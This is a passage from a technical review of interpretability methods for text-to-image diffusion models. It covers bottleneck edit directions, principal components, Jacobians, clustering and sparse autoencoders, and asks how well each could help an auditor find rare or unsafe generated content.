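To find a smile vector, Kwon and colleagues wrote two descriptions, "face" and "smiling face". CLIP encodes both, and the difference $\Delta T$ represents the requested change. CLIP also encodes the model's estimates of the finished image with and without the edit, and their difference $\Delta I$ represents the actual change. Training minimises

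$$1 - \cos(\Delta I, \Delta T)$$

plus a penalty for altering the picture too much. The image model stays fixed, and only a small network that reads $h$ and outputs the vector to add is trained. Training took about 20 minutes on three GPUs with 1,000 images. In a study with 80 participants, people preferred the results to those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole image model, 95% of the time for ordinary facial attributes and 63% of the time for looks that the training photographs didn't contain.

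With CLIP guiding the edits, a model trained on photographs of celebrities produced Neanderthals and Pixar characters, and one trained on churches produced factories. CLIP can evidently push a model towards images it would hardly ever produce unprompted. An auditor who found a bottleneck vector that produces nudity therefore wouldn't have shown that ordinary users are likely to see any.

Haas and colleagues used labels instead of descriptions. They generated faces, scored them for 40 attributes with an existing classifier, and took the highest- and lowest-scoring images for each attribute. The direction is the average difference between their activations:

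$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_i^+ - h_i^-\big)$$

For smiling, this calculation found a usable direction in the bottleneck from a few labelled examples, but it needed more than 200 when applied to the starting noise. That could help an auditor who has found only a few strange pictures and wants to find more.

As with sliders, the direction also picks up whatever tends to accompany the attribute, such as age in the case of glasses. Haas and colleagues corrected for this by removing the part of one direction that lies along another:

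$$v_{1\perp 2} = v_1 - \frac{\langle v_1, v_2\rangle}{\|v_2\|^2}\,v_2$$

They tested five edits on random samples of 100 faces and used CLIP to score how much each attribute changed.

| Edit | Intended change, original direction | Largest other change, original direction | Intended change, corrected direction | Largest other change, corrected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.31 (gender) | 0.24 | 0.20 (glasses) |
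| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.68 (age) | 0.38 | 0.36 (hat) |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.59 | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.58 (age) | 0.39 | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.44 | 0.13 (smile) |

With the original directions, adding a smile, glasses or a hat changed some other attribute more than the intended one. With the correction, the intended attribute changed the most in all five cases, though sometimes only by a small margin. But the correction made one side effect worse, raising the glasses edit's effect on the hat score from 0.14 to 0.36. Like preservation prompts for sliders, the correction requires a list of the attributes to protect.

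Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, managed without CLIP or a classifier during training by leaving a word out of the prompt. For the concept "female", they had Stable Diffusion 1.4 generate 1,000 images of "a photo of a woman". They then added noise to these images and asked the same model to remove it, given only the prompt "a photo of a person" and an adjustable vector $c$ at the bottleneck. Training looks for

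$$c^* = \arg\min_c \sum \big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^+, t, y^-, c)\big\|^2$$

Here $x_t^+$ is a noisy picture of a woman and $y^-$ is the prompt without "woman". The model's weights are fixed, so the error can fall only if $c$ supplies information that the prompt lacks. After 10,000 training steps, adding $c$ at the bottleneck makes new images show women. Like a slider, the vector can also encode anything else the training images have in common.

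These vectors also worked on images unlike those they were learned from. A "running" vector learned from pictures of dogs also produced running cats and people. Li and colleagues also learned "male" and "female" vectors from the prompt "person" and added one or the other at random when generating people in 36 professions. On average, the more common gender's share fell from 84% to about 59%, as judged by CLIP. Similar vectors against sexual and violent content reduced the share of inappropriate images. For sexual content, learning a vector from images generated with an instruction to avoid such content worked better than learning a vector for the content and subtracting it.

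### Directions without a named concept

Defining a direction by leaving a word out of a prompt still requires someone to choose the word. Skierś and colleagues make the same objection to opposing pairs, which cannot uncover an attribute that nobody knew to vary. Several researchers have therefore searched the bottleneck for directions without naming a concept.

Haas and colleagues began with principal component analysis. They generated random faces, saved the bottleneck activations, and extracted the components for each denoising step. The first components from all the steps formed one editing direction, the second components formed another, and so on. Several of these directions changed pose, gender, age or smiling. Random vectors of the same length had only minor effects, and longer ones damaged the image.

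Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) got weaker results in *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*. They collected bottleneck activations from 1,000 random images and extracted the principal components, but edits along these components mainly changed colours. Expression, rotation and age changed somewhat, but with severe distortion or several attributes changing together. The results may differ because of details of the set-up, since Haas and colleagues analysed each denoising step separately. Both groups judged the components by looking at example edits, and neither counted how many had a clear meaning, so the evidence shows that principal components can find familiar attributes of faces but not how reliably they do so.

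Rare content is a bigger problem for an auditor because, as with SliderSpace, principal components favour attributes that are common in the sample. If two attributes shift the activations by the same distance $m$, one that appears in half the images adds $0.25\,m^2$ to the variance, while one that appears in 1 image out of 10,000 adds about $0.0001\,m^2$. The rare attribute would need to shift the activations 50 times as far to add as much variance. A sample of 1,000 images also has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it.

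Haas and colleagues' other method examines a single image, so it doesn't depend on how often an attribute appears. It asks which small changes at the bottleneck would alter the picture most:

1. Generate an image, stop at one denoising step, and record the noisy image $x_t$ and the bottleneck activation $h_t$.
2. Hold $x_t$ fixed and consider how the predicted noise responds to small changes in $h_t$. The Jacobian $J_t = \partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t,h_t)/\partial h_t$ is the matrix of these responses, with one entry for every pair of output and bottleneck numbers.
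3. Find the vector $v$ of length 1 that makes $\|J_t v\|$ as large as possible, then the perpendicular vector with the next largest effect, and so on. These are the right singular vectors of $J_t$.
4. Add each vector at the bottleneck during generation, usually at every denoising step, and look at what changes.

Because $x_t$ is fixed, the changes that most affect the predicted noise also most affect the estimate of the finished image.

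Computing the full Jacobian would take a great deal of computation and memory. The face model's bottleneck has 32,768 numbers (an 8×8 grid with 512 at each position) and its output has 196,608, so the matrix would have about 6.4 billion entries. Haas and colleagues avoided computing it in full by using power iteration, which starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by $J_t^{T}J_t$. Automatic differentiation can carry out each multiplication without storing the matrix. Each multiplication stretches the part of the vector along a singular direction by the square of that direction's strength. If one direction has strength 3 and another has strength 1, the part along the first grows ninefold each time while the part along the second stays the same size, so after five rounds the first has grown 59,049 times as much as the second.

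On faces, this method found local changes that principal components had missed, including opening and closing the eyes or mouth and raising the eyebrows. Vectors from one image had similar effects on others. A person can also limit the search to part of the picture by marking a region and ignoring the model's output elsewhere. *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis* (2024) separates the directions that several regions share, which produce global edits, from those specific to one region, which produce local edits.

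The Jacobian method avoids the frequency problem, but it ranks directions by how much they change the model's output, so a small but alarming detail could rank below a turn of the head. Marking a region might help, but the auditor would first have to suspect that region. The method also describes small changes around one picture, and rare content may lie beyond their reach. Haas and colleagues didn't test it on unsafe or memorized images.

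Park and colleagues used the Jacobian to find changes to the noisy image $x_t$ that most affect the bottleneck, whereas Haas and colleagues used it to find changes to the bottleneck that most affect the output. Park and colleagues then edited the noisy image itself. To get directions that work on any picture, they matched the most similar directions from different images and averaged them. This worked best at the start of generation, when the leading directions were most similar across images. Edits at that point changed coarse attributes such as hair length, and edits halfway through changed make-up and wrinkles. A direction for long hair also turned a man into a woman, which Park and colleagues attribute to the small number of long-haired men in the training images.

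The same procedure found fewer meaningful directions in Stable Diffusion, and some caused abrupt changes. Different images shared directions only when they had the same prompt, so an auditor would have to repeat the search for each prompt, as with SliderSpace. Park and colleagues suggested that the compressed latent space, classifier-free guidance or cross-attention might be responsible, but didn't establish the cause.

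In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a set of directions from scratch. For each training example, they generated an image with and without a randomly chosen direction applied at a random strength. A second network, the reconstructor, was trained to predict from both images which direction they had used and how strongly. Training the directions and the reconstructor together rewards directions with recognisably different effects. With this objective alone, the method turned every picture into a few fixed, meaningless patterns that were easy to tell apart. They prevented this by adding a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish edited images from unedited ones, and rewarding edits that it mistook for unedited images.

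They then asked human assessors whether each direction produced a smooth, consistent and easily understood change.

| Training images | Directions | Reconstructor's accuracy | Share judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 32 | 77% | 52% |
| Anime faces | 128 | 85% | 36% |
| Celebrity faces | 256 | 93% | 28% |
| Dogs | 256 | 87% | 31% |

For celebrity faces, the reconstructor could usually identify the direction, but people found a clear meaning only about a quarter of the time. This is partly because Zhang and colleagues deliberately asked for more directions than they thought the data contained, which produced many mixtures, such as the thickness and width of a digit changing together. The test also required the same change in every example, so a direction that did something disturbing to one face in eight would have failed, even though an auditor might find it the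 most interesting.

Other researchers have used contrastive learning, which rewards a direction for having similar effects on different images and for differing from the other directions. NoiseCLR, the best-known example, adds its learned directions to the noise predictions at intermediate denoising steps, so it doesn't search the bottleneck. *SCALEX* (2025) objects that NoiseCLR, principal components and Jacobians all require a person to inspect and interpret the directions, which limits their use on a large scale. Li and colleagues also object that the directions such methods find depend on the training data, and that those relevant to fairness and safety are especially likely to be missing. The variance calculation makes this plausible, but they didn't run the unsupervised methods to check.

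### Grouping the images from one prompt

In *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Korada, Lolla and Biswas (2025) looked for groups of images instead of directions. Their method, SelfDebias, is meant to balance a model's output without anyone specifying what is unbalanced. It first generates 2,000 images from one prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and saves the bottleneck activations.

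Dividing the raw activations for "A face of a person" into two groups failed to separate men from women, although the bottleneck contains information about gender. Korada and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the finished image's CLIP vector from each activation. They trained it to make each prediction closer to its own image's vector than to those of other images. For faces, the predicted and actual vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.93.

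SelfDebias then groups the converted activations. It chooses the number of groups with the silhouette score, which measures how much closer each point lies to its own group than to the nearest other group, and then splits large groups. While generating new images, it estimates how a batch is distributed among the groups and adjusts the bottleneck activations to make the shares more equal.

For faces, this raised the share of men in an example set from 22% to 44%, and a measure of gender imbalance fell from 0.317 to 0.009. Two prompts for which Korada and colleagues had no obvious attribute to balance are more relevant here. The images for "a peaceful moment" divided into scenes with and without people, and those for "a fantasy creature" divided into humanoids and beasts that resembled dinosaurs. In this modest sense, the method surfaced differences that nobody had specified. It was less convincing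 at changing their proportions. Scenes without people fell from 20 out of 32 to 16 out of 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An auditor might not need the bottleneck to find such groups. The small network learns to imitate the CLIP vectors of finished images, which the auditor could calculate and group directly. The bottleneck activations are useful for changing an image while the model is still generating it. Because SelfDebias relies on CLIP, it can, like SliderSpace, miss differences that CLIP doesn't capture.

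Grouping also has trouble with rare content. Something that appears in one image in 10,000 would turn up 0.2 times on average in a set of 2,000. Even if a few examples did appear, a score averaged over all the images would change little if they were put in their own group. The groups can also be hard to interpret. When Korada and colleagues divided faces more finely, one of the five groups they illustrated consisted mainly of men, two had recognisable racial characteristics, and two were mixed.

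### Narrow tests and models without a bottleneck

Much of the evidence for easily interpreted bottleneck directions comes from models that generate only one kind of image. Faces are especially suitable because the training photographs are aligned, so an eye always falls in about the same part of the grid and a fixed vector can change it in every picture. When Haas and colleagues applied principal components and the Jacobian to models of churches and bedrooms, the directions were harder to interpret. A general text-to-image model has to generate churches, bedrooms and nearly everything else, so a short list of universal directions is less likely.

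Li and colleagues' results show that the bottleneck still contains useful information in broader models. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that bottleneck activations from different artists' pictures form separate clusters, even with considerable noise added. So the layer carries information about style, although Kwon and colleagues' edits rarely changed style. *CASL* replaces the short list of directions with a large dictionary by training a sparse autoencoder at the bottleneck.

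All these bottleneck methods assume a U-Net, but *Generative Models* (2026) describes diffusion transformers as a dominant family of image generators. Diffusion transformers have no bottleneck to search, and *Where and How to Perturb* (2025) notes that it is less clear which of their layers capture high-level meaning.

*SIA* shows that editing by adding a vector doesn't require a bottleneck. Gandikota and colleagues ran SliderSpace on Flux, but SliderSpace doesn't look for directions in the model's own activations. Neither result shows that a transformer has a single layer with all the properties Kwon and colleagues reported for the bottleneck. An auditor of a newer model would have to compare several layers to learn where searching for directions is worthwhile.

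## Training sparse autoencoders on diffusion activations

A list of principal components covers only the few dozen largest differences between images. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions but uses only a small share of them to describe any one activation. A direction can therefore go unused in almost every image and still describe a few images well. This makes SAEs more promising for rare content, although what they learn depends heavily on where and how they are trained.

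### Encoder, decoder and training loss

The encoder takes an activation $h$ of $d$ numbers and computes $n$ feature activations, where $n$ is usually several times $d$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{act}})\big)$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ produces a score for one feature. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU does the same to any negative scores that remain. Training adjusts the weights and the two offsets, $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{act}}$. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the surviving features:

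$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i z_i\, w_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its decoder direction. The sum has the same form as the one used for concept directions, but nobody chooses the concepts.

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Only one feature may be active, there are no offsets, and the encoder scores an activation by its dot product with each direction. The activation (1.2, 1.6) gets scores of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, so the SAE keeps the third feature and rebuilds the activation exactly. The activation (3, 1) gets scores of 3, 1 and 2.6, so the SAE keeps the first feature and rebuilds only (3, 0). Someone reading the features would find a strong first concept and no sign of the weaker second one.

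Training minimises the squared error $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$, which contains no term for words, objects or harm. Researchers still expect meaningful features, because if each of the image model's activations combines a few concepts, learning those concepts is an efficient way to reconstruct the activation from a few features.

A feature that never reaches the top $k$ has no effect on this error, so training never changes it. Researchers call such features dead. Surkov and colleagues counted a feature as dead once it had been inactive for 10 million training vectors. They and Tinaz and colleagues added an auxiliary loss to revive dead features. It takes the error that the active features leave, $e = h - \hat{h}$, and approximates it with up to 256 dead ones. If $\hat{e}$ is that approximation, the full loss is

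$$\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|e-\hat{e}\|^2$$

The second term moves dead features towards whatever the others fail to describe.

Some SAEs don't use TopK. *CASL* instead adds the penalty $\lambda \sum_i |z_i|$ to the squared error, which pushes feature activations towards zero. The number of active features varies, and the researcher has to find a $\lambda$ that balances sparsity against accuracy. TopK sets the limit directly, but it applies the same limit to a blank wall as to a crowded market. Tinaz and colleagues found features that were active only in a particular corner or along an edge, whatever the picture showed. They suspect that the SAE uses these when fewer than $k$ meaningful features are available. BatchTopK, which Yeung and colleagues used, keeps the highest scores across a whole batch, so complicated positions can use more features than plain ones.

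### Choosing what to train on

Surkov and colleagues chose layers by switching off each of SDXL Turbo's 11 cross-attention blocks in turn and looking at how the pictures changed. They trained SAEs on the four blocks with the largest effect. Tinaz and colleagues used the bottleneck block of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the nearest cross-attention block on each side of it. Other researchers train SAEs on the text encoder, but these SAEs are less likely to find concepts that the image model adds.

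Both groups trained their autoencoders on each block's update instead of its output. An update may not contain a concept that an earlier block added and the current block doesn't change. The output still contains that concept, along with everything else the model has accumulated, but a few very large components may dominate the output.

The prompts matter too, since an SAE learns only from the activations it receives. Surkov et al., Tinaz et al. and Yeung et al. all used LAION-COCO, which contains computer-written captions for web images, and the last two groups used a version filtered for aesthetic quality. These captions probably produce little of the imagery that worries an auditor. Adding prompts like those Schramowski et al. collected would make sense, even though it brings some prior expectations back into a method meant to work without them.

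The remaining choices are the size of the dictionary and the number of active features. Surkov and colleagues measured how both affect explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces, in one SDXL Turbo block. With 10 features active, increasing the dictionary from 640 features to 5,120 raised explained variance from 63% to 74%. With 5,120 features, allowing 20 to be active instead of 5 raised it from 68% to 79%. A larger dictionary takes longer to inspect, and more active features mean a longer list to read for every position in every image.

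Training an SAE can take little compute. An SAE that maps activations of 1,280 numbers to 5,120 features has about 13 million weights, compared with about 860 million in Stable Diffusion's denoising network. Tinaz and colleagues trained SAEs of this size in an hour or less on a single workstation GPU.

### Four blocks of SDXL Turbo

Surkov and colleagues gave their main SAEs 5,120 features per block, of which 160 can be active at each image position. They trained each SAE on the 384 million updates recorded for its block. They studied individual features mostly with an earlier set of SAEs, which allowed only 10 active features per position.

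They examined the most active features for a prompt describing a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. Features in the first block, which they associate with composition, corresponded to the sloth, the tuxedo and the party. Turning some of these features off removed the string lights or the people in the background. Features in the "detail" block matched smaller things, such as suit buttons, collars and an animal's lower jaw. The "style" block had features for shadows, lighting and the texture of animal hair.

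The fourth block, at the bottleneck, was harder to understand. Its features were active on recognisable regions, such as the lower right of a face or the left edge of the main object, but changing them hardly affected the image. This is surprising because Kwon and colleagues could edit faces well at the bottleneck. The two results are not directly comparable, though, because Kwon and colleagues trained vectors to produce a chosen effect and added them to the full activation, whereas these SAEs describe one block's update.

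Measurements support the distinction between composition and style. When Surkov and colleagues strongly suppressed features in the style block, pixels inside the features' active areas changed nearly five times as much as pixels elsewhere. In the composition block the ratio was only about 1.3, which means that a change in one place affected the whole picture. In RIEBench, their image-editing benchmark, edits to objects relied mostly on the detail block, and edits to colour, material or style relied mostly on the style block. An auditor looking for an unexpected object might therefore learn little from the style block alone.

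The researchers also tested whether each feature responds to one kind of image. For each feature, they drew ten images at random from the 5% that activated it most and calculated their average CLIP similarity. Features in the composition block averaged 0.76, compared with 0.57 for random images and 0.89 for images generated from the same prompt. Principal components of the same block scored between 0.58 and 0.66, depending on how many the researchers included. This is good evidence that SAE features are more consistent than principal components, but it doesn't show how much of the model's range the features cover.

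The SAEs, trained only on one-step images, also worked on longer runs. Explained variance stayed high throughout four-step SDXL Turbo and 20-step SDXL, and after the start, the active features changed little between steps. For example, adding a tiger-fur feature in SDXL put tiger texture on a cat or a pirate. For Flux Schnell, Surkov and colleagues trained a separate SAE with 12,288 features on one layer, then added features to the output of that layer and every later one. This also worked in Flux Dev, which needs more steps, but the researchers showed examples but no measurements.

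### Denoising time

Reusing a one-step SAE is convenient, but it may lack features for content that develops later in a run with many denoising steps. Researchers have tried several ways to include denoising time, and the choice affects whether an auditor can tell when something appeared in the image.

Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each recorded step. To test how early the layout appears, they first listed the objects each feature tended to coincide with. For a new image, they used the active features to predict where the object named by each noun in the prompt would appear, then compared the prediction with an automatic outline of the object in the finished picture. At the first step, the overlap between the two regions was about 26% of their combined area. With that much overlap, two regions of equal size would share about 41% of their area. The match is rough, and mistakes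 in the automatic outlines also lower the score, but the activations came from the network's first pass, before the sampler had removed any noise. Predictions improved until about the middle of the run and then levelled off.

They then changed the features at the bottleneck. To move an object, they added its features' directions in one quarter of the image and subtracted them elsewhere, testing ten objects in each of the four quarters. To change style, they added a single feature, such as one for cartoons, everywhere in the image, and counted the edit as successful if the picture's CLIP similarity to the target concept rose at all.

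| Stage of generation | Object in the chosen quarter | Successful style edits | LPIPS distance after style edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

Compared with the 25% success rate expected by chance, moving objects to a chosen quarter of the image worked well only in the first stage. Style edits at that stage mostly rearranged the scene, which explains their large LPIPS distance. The 78% success rate in the final stage reflects very small gains in similarity, about a third as large as those in the middle stage.

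These results suggest that an auditor could look for unwanted objects at the first step, while there is still time to stop or redirect the generation, and for unwanted styles later. But using separate SAEs for different steps makes it difficult to follow a concept between them, because a feature in one SAE has no fixed counterpart in the next. Tinaz and colleagues matched features by comparing the words attached to them, so mistakes in those labels could lead to wrong matches.

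Training a single SAE on all steps avoids the matching. According to *SharedSAE* (2026), SAeUron, a method for concept erasure, trains one SAE on a block's activations from the whole run, without the step number as an input. SharedSAE uses one dictionary for several U-Net blocks as well as all steps. The same feature can then appear in different blocks and at different steps, but its direction stays the same even if the model's representation of the concept changes.

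Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, let the SAE adjust to the step. Before encoding an activation, they rescale and shift it:

$$h_{\text{mod}} = h\,(1 + \text{scale}_t) + \text{shift}_t$$

The two adjustments depend on the denoising step $t$ and start from values that the image model already uses to adapt its own layers. They account for activations whose size can grow or whose average can change as noise is removed, while all steps share the same features.

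Yeung and colleagues instead made each feature describe the whole run. Their method, ReSAE, follows one image position at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 through six recorded steps. Simply joining the six activations into one long vector would be wasteful, since each is largely predictable from the one before. ReSAE therefore keeps the first activation and replaces every later one with the part that a linear prediction misses:

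$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

The SAE learns from the combined vector $[a_0, r_1, \dots, r_5]$. Suppose a hat appears at the third recorded step and stays. In the original activations, it affects that step and the three after it. If the linear prediction carries the hat forward correctly, it affects only $r_2$, so a feature for the hat can indicate when the hat appeared. Among the 3,840 features, 64% had at least three fifths of their effect at a single transition between steps, compared with 4% in an otherwise similar SAE trained on the original activations.

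To test this on known changes, the researchers took 290 pairs of prompts, such as one for a cat and one for a tiger, and switched from the first prompt to the second at one of four points in the run. A simple classifier then had to identify when the switch happened from the change in feature activations. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Design | Correct, using all features | Correct, using five features | Explained variance of activations | Explained variance of unpredicted changes |
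|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReSAE | 45% | 40% | 47% | 31% |
| Whole runs, original activations | 31% | 33% | 58% | 18% |
| Separate SAEs, unpredicted changes | 63% | 42% | 44% | 33% |
| One shared SAE | 35% | 32% | 53% | 20% |

Separate SAEs did best with all features because each feature belongs to one step, so the timing is clear from which features change. ReSAE's main advantage over them is that it can follow a feature through the run. It also located 60% of the switches without a classifier, using the timing of the five features that changed most. Explained variance can be a misleading way to choose an SAE, since the design in the table that reproduced the activations best was among the worst at locating a change.

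Knowing when something entered doesn't reveal what it was. Yeung and colleagues tried to predict the kind of edit, such as a new object or a new colour, from five features. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. ReSAE scored 0.51 and the SAE trained on original activations 0.55. The full activations scored only 0.57, so little of this information was easy to read even from them. The late features were also difficult to interpret. Of eight that the researchers selected by a fixed rule, only one had top images that all showed the same object, necklaces on display busts.

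The choice of design did not clearly affect steering either. ReSAE had the highest average among the designs at their default settings, but most differences were within the margin of error. A vector calculated without an SAE did about as well. For an audit, the way an SAE handles time therefore matters more for tracing a change than for steering.

### Diffusion transformers

SAEs don't need a bottleneck, so they carry over to newer models more easily than methods that search a bottleneck. Yeung and colleagues applied ReSAE to a diffusion transformer that takes class labels and switched the label partway through generation. A classifier using five ReSAE features identified the moment of the switch in 62% of cases, compared with 54% for an SAE like TIDE's and 33% by chance. But part of the signal was that earlier switches cause larger changes. After the researchers removed the size of the change,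 the two methods performed equally well with five features, though ReSAE kept a clear lead when the classifier could use all the features.

Huang and colleagues trained TIDE on PixArt, with one SAE for each of the model's 28 transformer blocks. The largest dictionaries had 73,728 features, 16 for each input dimension. On new data, the reconstructed activations had a cosine similarity of 0.964 to the originals. An SAE without the timestep adjustment scored 0.962, so the adjustment barely improved cosine similarity, though it reduced squared error by about a fifth. Training on a random sixteenth of the image positions improved similarity much more, raising the score of the SAE without the adjustment from 0.935 to 0.962.

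High similarity is also easier to achieve with many active features. Huang and colleagues give the sparsity as 5%. If that is the share of features that can be active, about 3,700 could be active at each position, which is too many for anyone to read through. Huang and colleagues found interpretable features for shadows, eagles' beaks and Rococo buildings by collecting 1,000 images of each target and looking for the features that responded. This shows that the dictionary contains familiar concepts, but it doesn't test discovery, because each search started from a known concept.

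The training activations also came from real photographs with added noise, not from pictures PixArt generated. If PixArt tends to add something absent from those photographs, TIDE may have had little opportunity to learn it.

Training SAEs was harder on Flux than on the smaller diffusion models used in earlier work, such as *Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2024). In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025), Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues applied the standard recipe to the output of a layer in Flux Schnell, a model with 12 billion parameters. More than 99% of the features died, with or without the auxiliary loss, leaving fewer than 1,000. These still explained over 60% of the variance, because most of the variance lay in a few dozen directions. Explained variance alone therefore would not have revealed that almost the entire dictionary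 was useless.

To solve this, they expressed each activation in terms of its principal components and rescaled every component to the same variance. Components that originally varied little then counted as much in training as those that varied a lot, and the share of dead features fell below 30%. This could also help an audit, because rare content may lie in the low-variance components. But those components may also contain noise, and the researchers didn't test whether the revived features included anything unsafe or unusual.

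A feature with a clear meaning sometimes had little effect on the image. Adding a feature for anime style changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Features for hats or faces may therefore be useful for detecting content even where they are poor at changing it. *D-Scope* (2026) also uses SAEs to analyse and steer diffusion transformers.

Shabalin and colleagues compared their SAEs with Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA), which builds its dictionary from actual activations. It goes through the training data and tries to rebuild each activation from the entries it already has. If the error exceeds a threshold, it adds that activation to the dictionary:

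$$D \leftarrow D \cup \{h : \mathrm{error}(h, D) > \tau\}$$

A search procedure called gradient pursuit then selects a few entries to describe each new activation, so no encoder needs training. Building a dictionary can take minutes, and every entry can be traced to the image it came from. On Flux, ITDA rebuilt activations better than SAEs with dictionaries of similar size, and a language model could explain its entries about as well as SAE features. When the researchers inspected examples themselves, ITDA's entries more often represented colours, textures and regions, while the SAE's features represented objects.

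ITDA's rule is interesting for auditors because a single strange activation can enter the dictionary if the existing entries describe it badly, whereas an SAE learns a feature only when there are enough examples for it to reduce the average error. But an activation can be hard to rebuild for uninteresting reasons, such as unusual noise, and the bias towards colours and textures suggests that many entries would be of little use in an audit.

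### What a dictionary can leave out

Dead features are the easiest gap to notice. Surkov and colleagues had none after training on SDXL Turbo, which is encouraging, but the definition of "dead" may work against rare content. If a feature counts as dead after ten million training vectors without activating, that window covers about 39,000 images at 256 positions per image. For a concept that appears in one image out of 100,000, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that none of those images contains it. A working feature for the concept would then count as dead, and the auxiliary loss would start training it to represent something else. Yeung and colleagues declared features dead after only 2,000 training examples, which makes this more likely.

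Even with no dead features, an SAE leaves out part of each activation. With 20 active features, Tinaz and colleagues' SAEs explained 45% to 65% of the variance in the prompted pass, depending on the block and the step. The missing part may be mostly noise, but an average can't establish that. Suppose one image in 10,000 contains a disturbing object that covers 20 of its 256 positions. Among Surkov and colleagues' 384 million training vectors, only about 3,000 would represent the object, or less than 0.001%. An SAE could miss the object entirely with almost no effect on its explained variance.

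Successful steering can hide the same problem. Surkov et al. and Tinaz et al. added feature directions to the original activation instead of replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction. This is sensible because it preserves whatever the SAE fails to describe, but it also means that good-looking edits are not evidence of a complete dictionary.

A more basic doubt is whether training the same SAE again would produce the same features. Training begins with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs that differ only in their seed. Their features are paired to make the overall similarity as high as possible, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A feature counts as shared if it has the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7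 in each. Only 30% of features were shared in an SAE with about 131,000 features for the language model Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in a smaller SAE for a smaller language model.

Many of the features that only one SAE found had clear meanings, so they weren't simply failures. Training more SAEs helps less than one might expect. About 35% of the smaller SAE's features were still unique after eight more runs, compared with the 1% or so expected if each feature had an independent 42% chance of reappearing in each run. Evidently some features reappear in almost every run and others in hardly any. The features that were active least often also tended to reappear least, which suggests that SAEs may miss rare content.

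Larger dictionaries and more active features both reduced the overlap. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), matches between seeds similarly fell from 87% with 4,096 features to 55% with 32,768, though the larger SAE also had twice as many active features. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), 64% of features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. The settings that help an SAE describe more may therefore make its individual features less dependable.

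These percentages don't transfer directly to image models. Yeung and colleagues trained only one SAE for each of their designs, so their comparison doesn't measure the effect of changing the seed. When SAEs take as little compute to train as those of Tinaz and colleagues, an auditor could train several and check which features recur. A feature that recurs is more likely to reflect something in the image model. If one SAE has no feature for some content, that is only weak evidence that the model can't draw it.

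*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) argues, based on language models, that features that vary with the seed can still lie in the same larger region of activation space, so different SAEs may be dividing up the same information differently. It also compared a trained language model with one whose weights were random. SAEs on the random model had few stable features, yet automatic descriptions of those features could still score well. A plausible description therefore can't replace checking a second seed.

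*Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability of SAE features to the encoder and decoder being free to learn separate weights, and its training method increased the agreement between seeds. *Neighbor Crowding* offers a stability check that takes less compute, using six statistics from a single SAE to predict which features would be stable (AUROC 0.87). How often a feature was active was a much weaker predictor (AUROC 0.61), so an auditor shouldn't dismiss a feature as unreliable just because it is rare.

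## Labelling and searching thousands of features

A trained SAE gives an auditor numbered features without names. Surkov and colleagues' four main SAEs for SDXL Turbo have a total of 20,480 features, and looking at each for 30 seconds would take about 170 hours. An auditor's findings therefore depend on how well the labels describe the features and which features the auditor looks at first.

### Looking at the images that activate a feature

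The simplest way to interpret a feature is to generate many images, rank them by how active the feature is, and look at the top of the list. Tinaz and colleagues use a ranking they took from Surkov and colleagues, which averages the feature's activation over the whole image:

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x,y} z_{x,y}$$

Here $z_{x,y}$ is the activation at position $(x,y)$ on an $H \times W$ grid. Top images chosen this way helped Tinaz and colleagues recognise that feature 1722 in one of their SAEs represented a cartoon look and feature 2137 represented paintings.

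Averaging favours content that fills the picture. Suppose a feature has an activation of 20 at the four positions a small object covers in one image and 0 elsewhere, and 0.5 at all 256 positions in another. The averages are 0.31 and 0.5, so the image with the weak, widespread activation ranks higher. Ranking by the strongest single position, as *D-Scope* does, puts the image with the small object first. That makes more sense for an audit, since an alarming detail may be small.

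The top images for one feature often have several things in common, so it helps to see where in each image the feature is active. Surkov and colleagues also built an app, SAEPaint, that lets a user paint a feature onto part of an image during generation and see what changes. Some features have no meaning to find, such as those that Tinaz and colleagues found in fixed corners or along edges, whose top images usually had no visible subject or style in common.

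### Captions from a vision-language model

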